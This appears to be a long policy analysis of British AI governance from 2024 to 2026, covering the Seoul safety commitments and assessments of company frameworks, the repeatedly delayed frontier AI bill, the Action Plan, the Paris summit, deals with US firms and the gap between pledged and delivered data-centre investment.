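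The summit is best known for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by companies. Sixteen organisations first agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is Chinese, although China's government had not joined the declaration. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page listed additional signatories by February 2025.

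Each company promised that, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it will manage severe risks. The table summarises the eight clauses of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), using the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| Clause | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
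| I | Assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release | Whether to assess them during training, and which outsiders' results to consider |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain them with examples | Where the thresholds lie, and whom to consult |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards are good enough |
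| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or release the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | Keep to clauses I to V, and assign people and resources to them | Who is in charge |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, and give trusted bodies more detail | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
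| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its compliance | Whether to involve outsiders at all |

Suppose a developer worries that a model could usefully help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Under clause II, the developer must say how much help would be intolerable. It then tests the model under clause I, and if the model comes close to that threshold, it adds the safeguards it described under clause III, such as a filter that blocks certain questions. If no safeguard works, clause IV commits the developer to withholding the model. This procedure is sensible and much more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguard, which is close to what Sunak meant by companies marking their own homework.

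The commitments set no penalty for a company that publishes nothing, publishes something inadequate or breaks its own framework. They also do not make anyone responsible for checking compliance. A signatory that fails to comply risks embarrassment and perhaps new legislation. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain the change and their reasons.

Clause VII is awkward for Britain. Companies are to share confidential details with trusted bodies, "including their respective home governments", defined as the government of the country where each company has its headquarters. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in Britain. A company may choose to treat AISI as a trusted body, but the promises gave Britain no special claim to the signatories' information, even though it had helped to arrange them.

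### Publication and content of the frameworks

Most of the large developers met the basic requirement. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that the eight without one included all three Chinese signatories. The others were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. Some of the eight might argue that they have no frontier model, but that is harder to argue for Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, neither of which had published a framework by mid-2026.

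The Seoul summit deserves credit for at most nine of the twelve, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks beforehand and the drafters had used these as models. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, reported a few days after the Paris summit that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral, and also Meta and xAI, even though those two had published documents.

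*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' content. It scores all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, if the framework does not mention the matter, to 100%, if it meets the highest standard. One researcher first scored each part, and two others reviewed all the scores.

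Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so closing much of the shortfall would not require new science. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, a criterion close to clause II. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

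The benchmark is deliberately higher than the Seoul commitments, so these percentages are not rates of compliance. A company could satisfy all eight clauses and still get a poor mark. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, not what they did, so a score may not reflect how careful a company is in practice. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although its framework had promised to share results. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a reason to treat that placing with some caution.

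### Whether the promises lasted

Frameworks can also get weaker after publication. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each significant change, Zhu checked whether the company's own account of the revision made clear that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies did not clearly announce 64% of 392 significant changes. Counting a vague mention of the general subject as an announcement lowers the figure to 30%. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which had published no explanation. Leaving aside newly added commitments, 75% of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. OpenAI,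 for instance, had promised to continue to enable "external research and government access". A later version kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned this.

This bears on the Seoul text, in which companies promised to explain changes and give reasons, but the evidence is weaker than the exact percentages suggest. Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models, made by Anthropic, did the first coding and the checks, and their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The headline figure also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. The finding that most changes weakened commitments seems more reliable, because it barely changed when other models recoded a sample.

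The most serious retreat is from clause IV. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Clause IV contains no exception for competition, so that condition is hard to reconcile with what they signed, although a company could reply that the commitments allowed it to change its approach if it gave reasons.

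For the index, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only one indicator recorded whether a company had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. Seven of the nine had signed, and five of those had published a framework. The grades therefore measure the companies' approach to safety in general, as judged by people who mostly think the danger is grave. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted the institute's long record of campaigning and reported Mistral's reply that the method penalises developers who let anybody download and inspect their models.

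*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier pledges that sixteen companies, many of them also Seoul signatories, had made to the American government from 2023. It scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledges, using what they had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17%. But companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so one that scored zero may still protect its weights.

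All these studies share that difficulty. Public documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and whether the promise has changed, and they can show that it has published nothing, but not whether it would really hold back a profitable model. An outside reviewer with access to the company could get closer to an answer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how reviewers could turn each vague commitment into specific controls and check those. The Seoul commitments allow a company to decline such a review.

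### Did the summits replace a law?

Ministers decided against a British AI law in March 2023, before they announced the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot have stopped one. More plausibly, the Bletchley and Seoul summits made that decision easier to maintain. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Bengio, whose report Britain had commissioned, welcomed the agreements but thought that regulation would have to accompany them. If ministers intend to legislate only once cooperation fails, as Birtwistle understood the February response, each new voluntary commitment gives them another reason to wait.

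The case for the summits is that a government needs to know what it is regulating. AISI gave Britain a team able to test frontier models, which the government had lacked when it wrote the white paper, and Bengio's report gave ministers a common account of the evidence. The frameworks were also useful to legislators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects companies to write a framework and send updates to the regulator. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Part of what companies promised voluntarily in Seoul is therefore now law, though not in Britain. Three companies had written frameworks before Seoul, so legislators might have had the idea anyway.

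Limited understanding of AI justified delaying some laws more than others. Sunak was right to wait on a statutory test for whether a model would help someone make a virus, because nobody in 2023 could have written a good one, and a bad one might have done harm by giving false assurance. But lawmakers needed little understanding of how models work to require companies to tell the government about very large training runs, or to publish safety plans and follow them. Biden imposed the reporting duty in the week of the Bletchley summit, and Sunak's government had sought views on something similar in its white paper. A British version would have covered fewer companies than the American one, but it would have given AISI a right to some of the information it had to ask for.

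## July 2024 to December 2025: a promised AI law gives way to a growth plan and a US deal

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising the legal powers over frontier developers that Sunak had declined to seek. In February 2024 Kyle had said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's briefing *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. At London Tech Week in June, he pointed out that the existing code was voluntary, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill*.

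*Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of the Labour Party's manifesto, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It also promised support for the AI sector, fewer planning barriers to data centres and a new office to help regulators approve products faster. Labour therefore presented the law as part of its growth programme.

The King's Speech of 17 July was more cautious. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names more than two dozen bills and draft bills in brackets beside the proposals they would carry out, but none beside the AI sentence. Bird & Bird also found nothing about the legislation's contents in the background notes, so officials probably had no bill ready.

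Kyle, now technology secretary, gave more detail on 26 July in a written statement titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2024). The law would apply to the few developers of the most powerful models and create no new rules for people using AI. It would also give AISI a permanent legal basis. Kyle argued that the law would help growth by ending developers' uncertainty about future rules, and said a consultation would follow "shortly".

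This plan was much narrower than the EU's AI Act, and it addressed the gap the Conservatives had left in 2023. A recruitment company with biased software would still have answered to the existing regulators, but the American developer of the underlying model would have had duties of its own. The extent of those duties is unclear because ministers never published a draft. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* described a requirement to submit large language models to AISI for testing, but this would not have settled whether AISI could stop the release of a model that did badly.

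In the same statement, Kyle appointed Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had also worked for the Conservative government, to write a plan for AI and growth by September. The plan came out in January 2025. The government had not published the consultation on the law by the end of that year.

In November 2024 Kyle still planned to present the bill in the current session of Parliament, Tech Monitor reported. He told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements worked but that leading developers needed a legal obligation. The bill would also have put AISI at arm's length from DSIT, giving its researchers more independence from ministers trying to attract AI companies. According to Computing, Kyle assured technology firms that the bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which MPs add many unrelated measures.

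Later that month, the science minister told senior parliamentarians that the government might keep relying on a voluntary testing agreement with companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Hersey (2024) reported the remark on 22 November in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*. The minister left open whether the planned bill would make testing compulsory, which mattered most to developers. He was not abandoning the bill, since it could still give AISI a legal basis without a right to test anything.

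### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the UK government published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations. He wanted the government to invest in the computing, data and skills AI needs, spread its use through public services and business, and help British companies reach the frontier of AI. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, wrote in the official response that the plan would make the country "an AI superpower", the phrase Johnson's government had used in 2021.

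The best-known target is for the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies. Clifford recommended expanding its capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, and argued that this would take less than twenty times the spending because chips improve. The target covers only what he called sovereign compute, meaning machines that the public sector owns or allocates. He expected this to remain the smallest part of Britain's supply, behind privately owned data centres in the country and capacity shared with allies. Reaching the target would therefore help British researchers a good deal but do little to change Britain's position in the world.

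He proposed AI Growth Zones to attract the private data centres. Builders there would get faster planning decisions and help obtaining clean power. He suggested former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which already have energy capacity, and a pilot at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The UK government agreed to start at Culham with a 100-megawatt data centre that could grow to 500 megawatts.

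Clifford's most ambitious proposal was a unit with the power to work with private companies and build "national champions" at the frontier of AI. He argued that the existing leaders were too far ahead for the market alone to fund a British challenger, and he modelled the unit on the Japanese and Singaporean ministries that had steered industry in the 1960s. He reasoned that if progress continued, countries without a stake in advanced AI would leave decisions about it, including its safety, to others. If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from the investment in people and computers. This second claim is weaker, because chips lose value quickly and a failed champion could be expensive. The plan also used the £400 billion estimate that Narayan later traced to Google.

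Clifford called Britain's existing approach to regulation "a source of strength" and advised ministers to preserve it. The table lists his main recommendations on rules and regulators, with the government's replies.

| No. | Clifford's recommendation | Government reply, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Keep funding AISI, and quickly make clear how frontier models will be regulated | Agreed, with a consultation on a law and plans to make AISI a statutory body, due in spring 2025 |
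| 24 | Make the rules on mining text and data at least as competitive as the EU's | Pointed to a consultation already under way |
| 25 | Pay for regulators to build up expertise in AI | Agreed, with departments to assess the need before the 2025 spending review |
| 26 | Tell regulators, in ministers' guidance to them, to enable safe AI innovation | Agreed, where the law allows such guidance |
| 27 | Speed up AI in priority sectors, for example with sandboxes | Agreed |
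| 28 | Require all regulators to report each year on how they have enabled growth through AI | Agreed, but would "request" reports, and only from regulators with significant AI work |

Clifford asked regulators mainly to help AI spread. The annual reports would give figures such as how long a regulator took to issue guidance or decide on a licence. These figures would make a slow regulator look bad, and might make one that quickly approved a harmful product look good until the harm emerged. He suggested creating a central body with "higher risk tolerance" if the reports did not change regulators' behaviour. Its licences for trials of AI products would override sector rules, and it would take on the legal liability.

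On frontier models, however, he did not argue against a law. He wanted ministers to settle the rules quickly, and thought any law should above all preserve the trust and cooperation AISI had built with developers. Companies were giving AISI access voluntarily, and a badly drafted duty could lead them to share only the legal minimum. But a voluntary arrangement also gives the testers a reason to avoid annoying the companies they test.

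When Kyle presented the plan to MPs, he said he was accepting all 50 recommendations. In its written response, the government fully agreed to 47. It partly agreed to create a licensable collection of British media for training AI and to open visa routes to graduates of more foreign universities, and it gave no verdict on text and data mining. Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, also shows that Kyle's opening statement covered data centres, energy and £14 billion of investment that companies had promised that week, but did not mention the law on frontier models. The commitment to that law was in the table at the back of the written response.

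Alan Mak, for the Conservatives, asked why Labour had cut £1.3 billion for public supercomputers the previous July, when Clifford now wanted more of them. Kyle replied that the Conservatives had announced the projects without allocating the money. Even if that was true, Labour was partly replacing capacity it had cancelled six months earlier.

### The Paris summit

On 10 February 2025, as governments gathered in Paris for the third summit in the series, the science minister Lord Vallance told the House of Lords that the government remained committed to legislation and was still refining its proposals. Vallance was a former chief scientific adviser, and the Conservatives had in 2023 cited his warning against rushed regulation. Asked which areas existing regulators did not cover, he named the control of frontier models, which he called "the unregulated area", according to Hansard (2025). Viscount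 Camrose, a Conservative, complained that Labour's silence about the bill was creating difficulties for AI laboratories and their customers.

The next day Britain and the US declined to sign the summit's closing statement. Fifty-eight countries, including China, India, France, Canada and Japan, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text. But the spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

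The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), supports the complaint about security. The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable, and to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. They gave safety one short paragraph, which praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which had concerned governments at Bletchley. The complaint about governance is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had promoted, also contained little practical governance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify what ministers disagreed with in the statement.

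Many people suspected that Britain had followed the US. Reports before the summit closed said American officials objected to wording such as "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025). JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Downing Street denied any connection and said the decision was about Britain's national interest. Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported a similar reply from Starmer's spokesperson. The Law Gazette noted that the US gave no official reason for refusing, and judged that the two governments had apparently refused for opposing reasons, Britain because it found the statement too vague and the Trump administration because it opposed heavy regulation.

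Both explanations may be partly right. The government's stated objection fits the document, but if vagueness had been its only concern, it could have signed and published its reservations. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checker Full Fact thought the refusal endangered Britain's reputation as a leader in safe AI.

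### A new name for AISI and agreements with developers

Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests, since cybersecurity and biotechnology had been priorities at Bletchley. But the change did exclude subjects that critics of the first summit had wanted governments to take more seriously. "Security" was also easier to defend in Washington, where the new administration associated AI safety with excessive regulation and censorship. The US renamed its own AI Safety Institute in June, about four months after Britain, so Kyle may have anticipated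 the American decision but was not copying it.

On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic. Similar agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

| Company | Date | Main intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | Explore the use of its Claude models in public services, and work with AISI on security risks |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | Explore investment in British data centres and uses of its models in areas such as justice and education, and share technical information with AISI |
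| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Give British scientists priority access to some research tools, open an automated materials laboratory in Britain, and do safety research with AISI |

All three are memoranda of understanding, which record the parties' intentions without creating legal duties. They could neither oblige a company to hand over a model nor stop ministers from legislating. But they changed the companies' relationship with DSIT, which was supposed to be writing binding rules for these developers while also discussing how the government might use their products and where they might build. A company in that position doesn't need to ask for lighter rules, because officials already know what they might lose by annoying it.

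### Delays to the bill

In late February, The Guardian reported, citing three unnamed people in the Labour Party, that ministers had postponed the AI bill until at least the summer. City AM attributed the delay to the American government's opposition to regulation and to ministers' fear of discouraging investment, particularly from American technology firms. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*, which relied on the Guardian report, said that ministers were trying to please the Trump administration. It also quoted Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, who was worried by the delay.

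In the spring another dispute took up the government's time, this one over its bill on the use of data. The House of Lords kept adding a duty on AI developers to be open about the copyright works they used. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2025) recorded that the Lords voted for the duty on 12 May, the Commons removed it two days later, the Lords restored it in a revised form, and the Commons rejected it again on 22 May.

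By June, Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Seven months earlier he had promised the industry a narrow bill, which would have been easier to write and pass. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, citing The Guardian, reported that the broader bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might come in May 2026. Adding copyright meant that rules on testing frontier models would have to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries.

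On 25 June an MP asked when the proposals would arrive. The minister Chris Bryant replied that he would introduce them "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Eleven months earlier, Kyle had promised to consult on them "shortly". Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September, and PoliticsHome's opinion article *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) urged her to deliver the law he had promised. On 17 November the government told the Lords that it could not confirm the timing of any bill, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

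### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Starmer and President Donald Trump signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The deal is a memorandum of understanding between the two governments on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain to coincide with it, including £22 billion from Microsoft, but the deal does not oblige them to carry out these plans.

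On AI, the governments planned joint research, cooperation on data centres and policies favourable to innovation. They also wanted AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work together on measuring and testing advanced models. This was useful to Britain because most frontier developers are American. The text did not require Britain to abandon or delay an AI law and created no binding duties for either side.

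The memorandum was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate trade agreement that the two countries had reached in May. In mid-December, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the technology deal because it was unhappy with that progress. Unnamed officials described complaints about British food standards and the digital services tax, a 2% charge on the revenue of large online platforms. These complaints had little to do with frontier AI. The British government said it remained committed to the deal.

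The condition meant that cooperation on AI depended on disputes about food and tax. The US reportedly suspended the deal even though Britain had no frontier AI law for it to object to. If ministers held back the bill to secure good relations on technology, they gained less than they might have expected.

### The AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 Kendall proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test AI products while the government temporarily suspended or changed particular rules. DSIT invited evidence on the idea and suggested health care, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as possible fields. Either central government or individual regulators could run the trials. Ministers said they would not relax protections such as consumer rights, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property.

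The proposal resembles Clifford's suggestion of licences that override sector rules, and goes further than the sandbox planned in the 2023 white paper. Suppose a hospital wants software to clear normal X-rays by itself, but a rule requires a doctor to sign off every scan. In an ordinary sandbox, the regulator could explain how to design the product around that rule. In the Growth Lab, it could suspend the rule at a few hospitals for a fixed time, monitor missed diagnoses, and end the trial if the results were bad. After a successful trial, ministers could consider changing the rule for everyone.

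This is a sensible way to deal with rules that assume a human professional will do the work, because a trial produces evidence that a consultation cannot. But it is hard to decide which rules count as safety protections. The requirement for a doctor's signature is arguably one, so the government's promise could either rule out many useful trials or mean less than it appears to. Patients would also bear some of the risk of a trial. Ministers would probably need an Act to create a general power to set rules aside, so DSIT was now consulting on a law to relax rules for AI, although it had not yet consulted on the promised law to regulate it.

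### Was the bill delayed to please Washington?

No minister publicly gave American pressure as a reason for the delay, and no published document does. The claim rests mainly on unnamed Labour sources in The Guardian's February report. Other outlets repeated it but added little independent evidence. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, an academic commentary, linked the delay to a wider effort to avoid tariffs and stay on good terms with the new administration, and attributed that explanation to the media. The Labour sources may well know what happened, but they may also have wanted the bill to go ahead and hoped that an embarrassing story would help.

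The government's explanation for the delay changed. In February, Vallance said the proposals needed more work because the technology was complicated and moving quickly. In June, Kyle said he wanted a more comprehensive bill. Vallance's point is reasonable, but Kyle had already addressed it in July 2024 by limiting the law to a few developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, drawing on press reports, described a bill that would only give legal force to companies' existing commitments and make AISI an arm's-length body. Such a bill would have needed careful definitions, but not a full account of how AI will develop.

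The dates only partly fit the American explanation. Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024, and the first report that voluntary testing might stay appeared 17 days later. The bill had been expected before Christmas and was already late when Trump took office in January. Ministers could have begun to hesitate as soon as he won. But something else was already slowing the work, because they had also failed to publish the consultation between July and November, when Biden was president and American policy was friendlier to safety testing.

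The copyright dispute is a good explanation for the change of plan in June 2025, because after the fight over the data bill, ministers could expect peers to attach copyright amendments to any AI bill. It doesn't explain earlier events well, since the government began its copyright consultation only in December 2024 and the votes that caused it most trouble came in May 2025.

Parliament had dozens of other bills to consider, which may explain why there was no Act by December 2025, although the session was expected to last almost two years, about twice the usual length. Lack of time doesn't explain why there was no consultation, because a government can publish one without using any time in Parliament, and DSIT had enough staff to invite evidence on the Growth Lab.

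Ministers also resisted Washington on the digital services tax, keeping it through a year of trade talks although American companies pay much of it. Giving up an unpublished AI bill would have been an easier concession, since it would have cost the Treasury nothing and few voters would have noticed. Fear of the American reaction probably contributed to the delay in February, but is unlikely to have been the only cause.

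Concern about investment would explain more of the pattern, including the slow start under Biden, though the direct evidence for it is also thin. Ministers maintained in public that a law would help investment, and Vallance told the Lords that getting regulation right was "good for investment and good for business". That belief would have given them a reason to hurry, so the delay suggests that they had become less sure of it or feared that American companies would disagree.

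## 2024 to 2026: how much of the promised investment arrived

By late 2026 companies had delivered part of what they had promised to build in Britain, but two of the projects ministers had promoted most were in trouble. Google had opened a data centre in Hertfordshire, and Microsoft had nearly finished two more, in west London and Newport. But OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, its plan to run models on chips installed in Britain, and Microsoft had withdrawn from a site in Essex where it had promised the country's largest AI supercomputer.

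The government's totals are a poor measure of progress because they cover pledges, not spending. In January 2026 an official summary put the investment pledged over the previous year at £68 billion. That figure presumably includes the £31 billion that companies announced alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, so adding the two would probably count the same pledges twice.

### The largest pledges

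Most of the sums below come from the UK government's press release for that deal, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*. Nscale is a young British company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power. Blackstone is an American investment firm.

| Company | Date and sum | Purpose | New money? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2025, £22bn for 2025–28 | Data centres, chips and running costs | Partly: half is for operations, including existing staff | Two data centres nearly complete in June; left the Essex site in October |
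| Google | September 2025, £5bn over two years | A data centre at Waltham Cross, engineering and research | Unclear: the sum includes research at DeepMind | Data centre open; the two years end in 2027 |
| Blackstone | Before September 2025, £10bn | Data centres at Cambois, near Blyth | No: ministers counted an earlier pledge towards a new growth zone | Due to open in 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2025, no sum given | Stargate UK: 8,000 chips at first, perhaps 31,000 later | A new project | Paused in April 2026, with no restart date |
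| Nscale | September 2025, no sum given | Up to 60,000 chips, for Stargate UK and the Essex supercomputer | Overlaps with OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans | No grid power in Essex until the 2030s |
| Salesforce | September 2025, £1.4bn to 2030 | Research teams and its wider British business | Yes, on top of $4bn pledged in 2023 | Period still running |

### How the £31 billion adds up

The press release gives sums for seven companies. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce are in the table. The other four are the computing company CoreWeave (£1.5 billion), AI Pathfinder (just over £1 billion), BlackRock (£500 million) and Scale AI (£39 million). The seven sums total about £31.4 billion. Ministers credited the money to American firms, but AI Pathfinder is British, and the total without it is £30.4 billion.

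Microsoft accounts for 70% of the total. Microsoft (2025) announced $30 billion (£22 billion) for the four years from 2025 to 2028, of which $15 billion was capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure. That is about £11 billion, or £2.75 billion a year. The other $15 billion was for continuing operations in Britain, including its 6,000 employees there, who make games, sell software and do research. Microsoft would presumably have employed most of them anyway.

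Even the capital half may not be entirely new, because it overlaps by almost two years with Microsoft's three-year pledge of £2.5 billion from November 2023. The company did not separate the two in its announcement. By June 2026 it valued the same $30 billion at £23 billion, with the extra billion coming from the exchange rate (Hardman, 2026, *Building the foundations of the UK's intelligence economy*).

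Taking out Microsoft's operating costs reduces the £31.4 billion to £20.4 billion. The amount for new construction must be lower still, because Google's £5 billion also covers research and CoreWeave's pledge also covers operations.

Totals compiled outside government can also err by counting money twice. *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, an analysis by the defence and security think tank RUSI, lists £11 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia next to £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. Those three alone exceed £31 billion. Nvidia mainly sells chips that other companies install, so adding the value of its chips to the cost of the data centres that contain them probably counts some money twice. The government gave no sum for Nvidia, so it avoided this problem.

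### Growth zones and the first-year report

Ministers presented the AI Growth Zone in north-east England as worth £30 billion. According to the UK government, Blackstone had already committed £10 billion to Cambois, and the zone's new status would improve the chances of attracting another £20 billion. That £20 billion, two-thirds of the total, had no named investor. Infrastructure Intelligence's *North-east AI Growth Zone to bring £30bn investment and 5,000 jobs* reported that Blackstone itself spoke of "projected investment".

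Ministers seem to have later dropped the £20 billion. *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, their January 2026 progress report, put investment in all five zones at £28.2 billion, less than they had claimed for the North East alone. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in May that companies had "committed" more than £28 billion and that work was under way at several sites.

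At least one other large part of that total looks doubtful. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (July 2026) reported on a Guardian investigation into a scheme in rural Scotland. The Guardian found that the scheme's plans to bring in as much power as a nuclear reactor produces had been misrepresented. The £28.2 billion appears to include this scheme, since subtracting £8.2 billion for Scotland and £10 billion for Cambois leaves exactly £10 billion for the other zones. If so, the total is a sum of developers' own estimates.

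The job estimates have a similar origin. Ministers said Cambois would create 4,000 jobs. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked for the source, the government named Northumberland County Council. Foxglove, a legal campaign group that worked on the figures with the Financial Times, then asked the council for its source. The council named QTS, the company seeking permission to build there.

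Officials reused QTS's figures for Cambois to estimate jobs in South Wales, where ministers had promised more than 5,000. DSIT (2026) explained the method in reply to another request from Foxglove. Officials took the 1,200 construction jobs and 400 operational roles that Cambois should create directly and scaled them up because the South Wales zone would have more capacity. They then multiplied by about 1.5 or 1.6, the usual way to allow for jobs at suppliers and local businesses. To reach 5,000, they must have assumed that South Wales would be about twice the size of Cambois. A developer knows how many people it plans to employ, but it also has a reason to estimate high while it is seeking planning permission. Three-quarters of the direct jobs are in construction and will end when the building work does.

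The government reported in January that it had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 commitments. It was marking its own work, and an action could count as met well before the public saw a result. Ministers still listed moving the growth zones "from designation to delivery" as work for the future. Outside reviewers were more reserved:

- The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, with work on regulatory sandboxes still going on.
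- The trade body techUK welcomed the progress but made its main point in the title of its response, *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026).
- Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* observed in September that the zones' figures mainly describe commitments.

Kendall was more modest about computing power than the Action Plan. She told an event that week that Britain should not "try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

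### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK together with Nscale and Nvidia. The plan was for up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 over time, at several sites including Cobalt Park in the north-east growth zone, according to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*. The aim was to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain for customers who could not send data abroad.

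OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. In a statement quoted in City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*, the company said it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Britain had no AI safety law, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) both linked the complaint about regulation to copyright.

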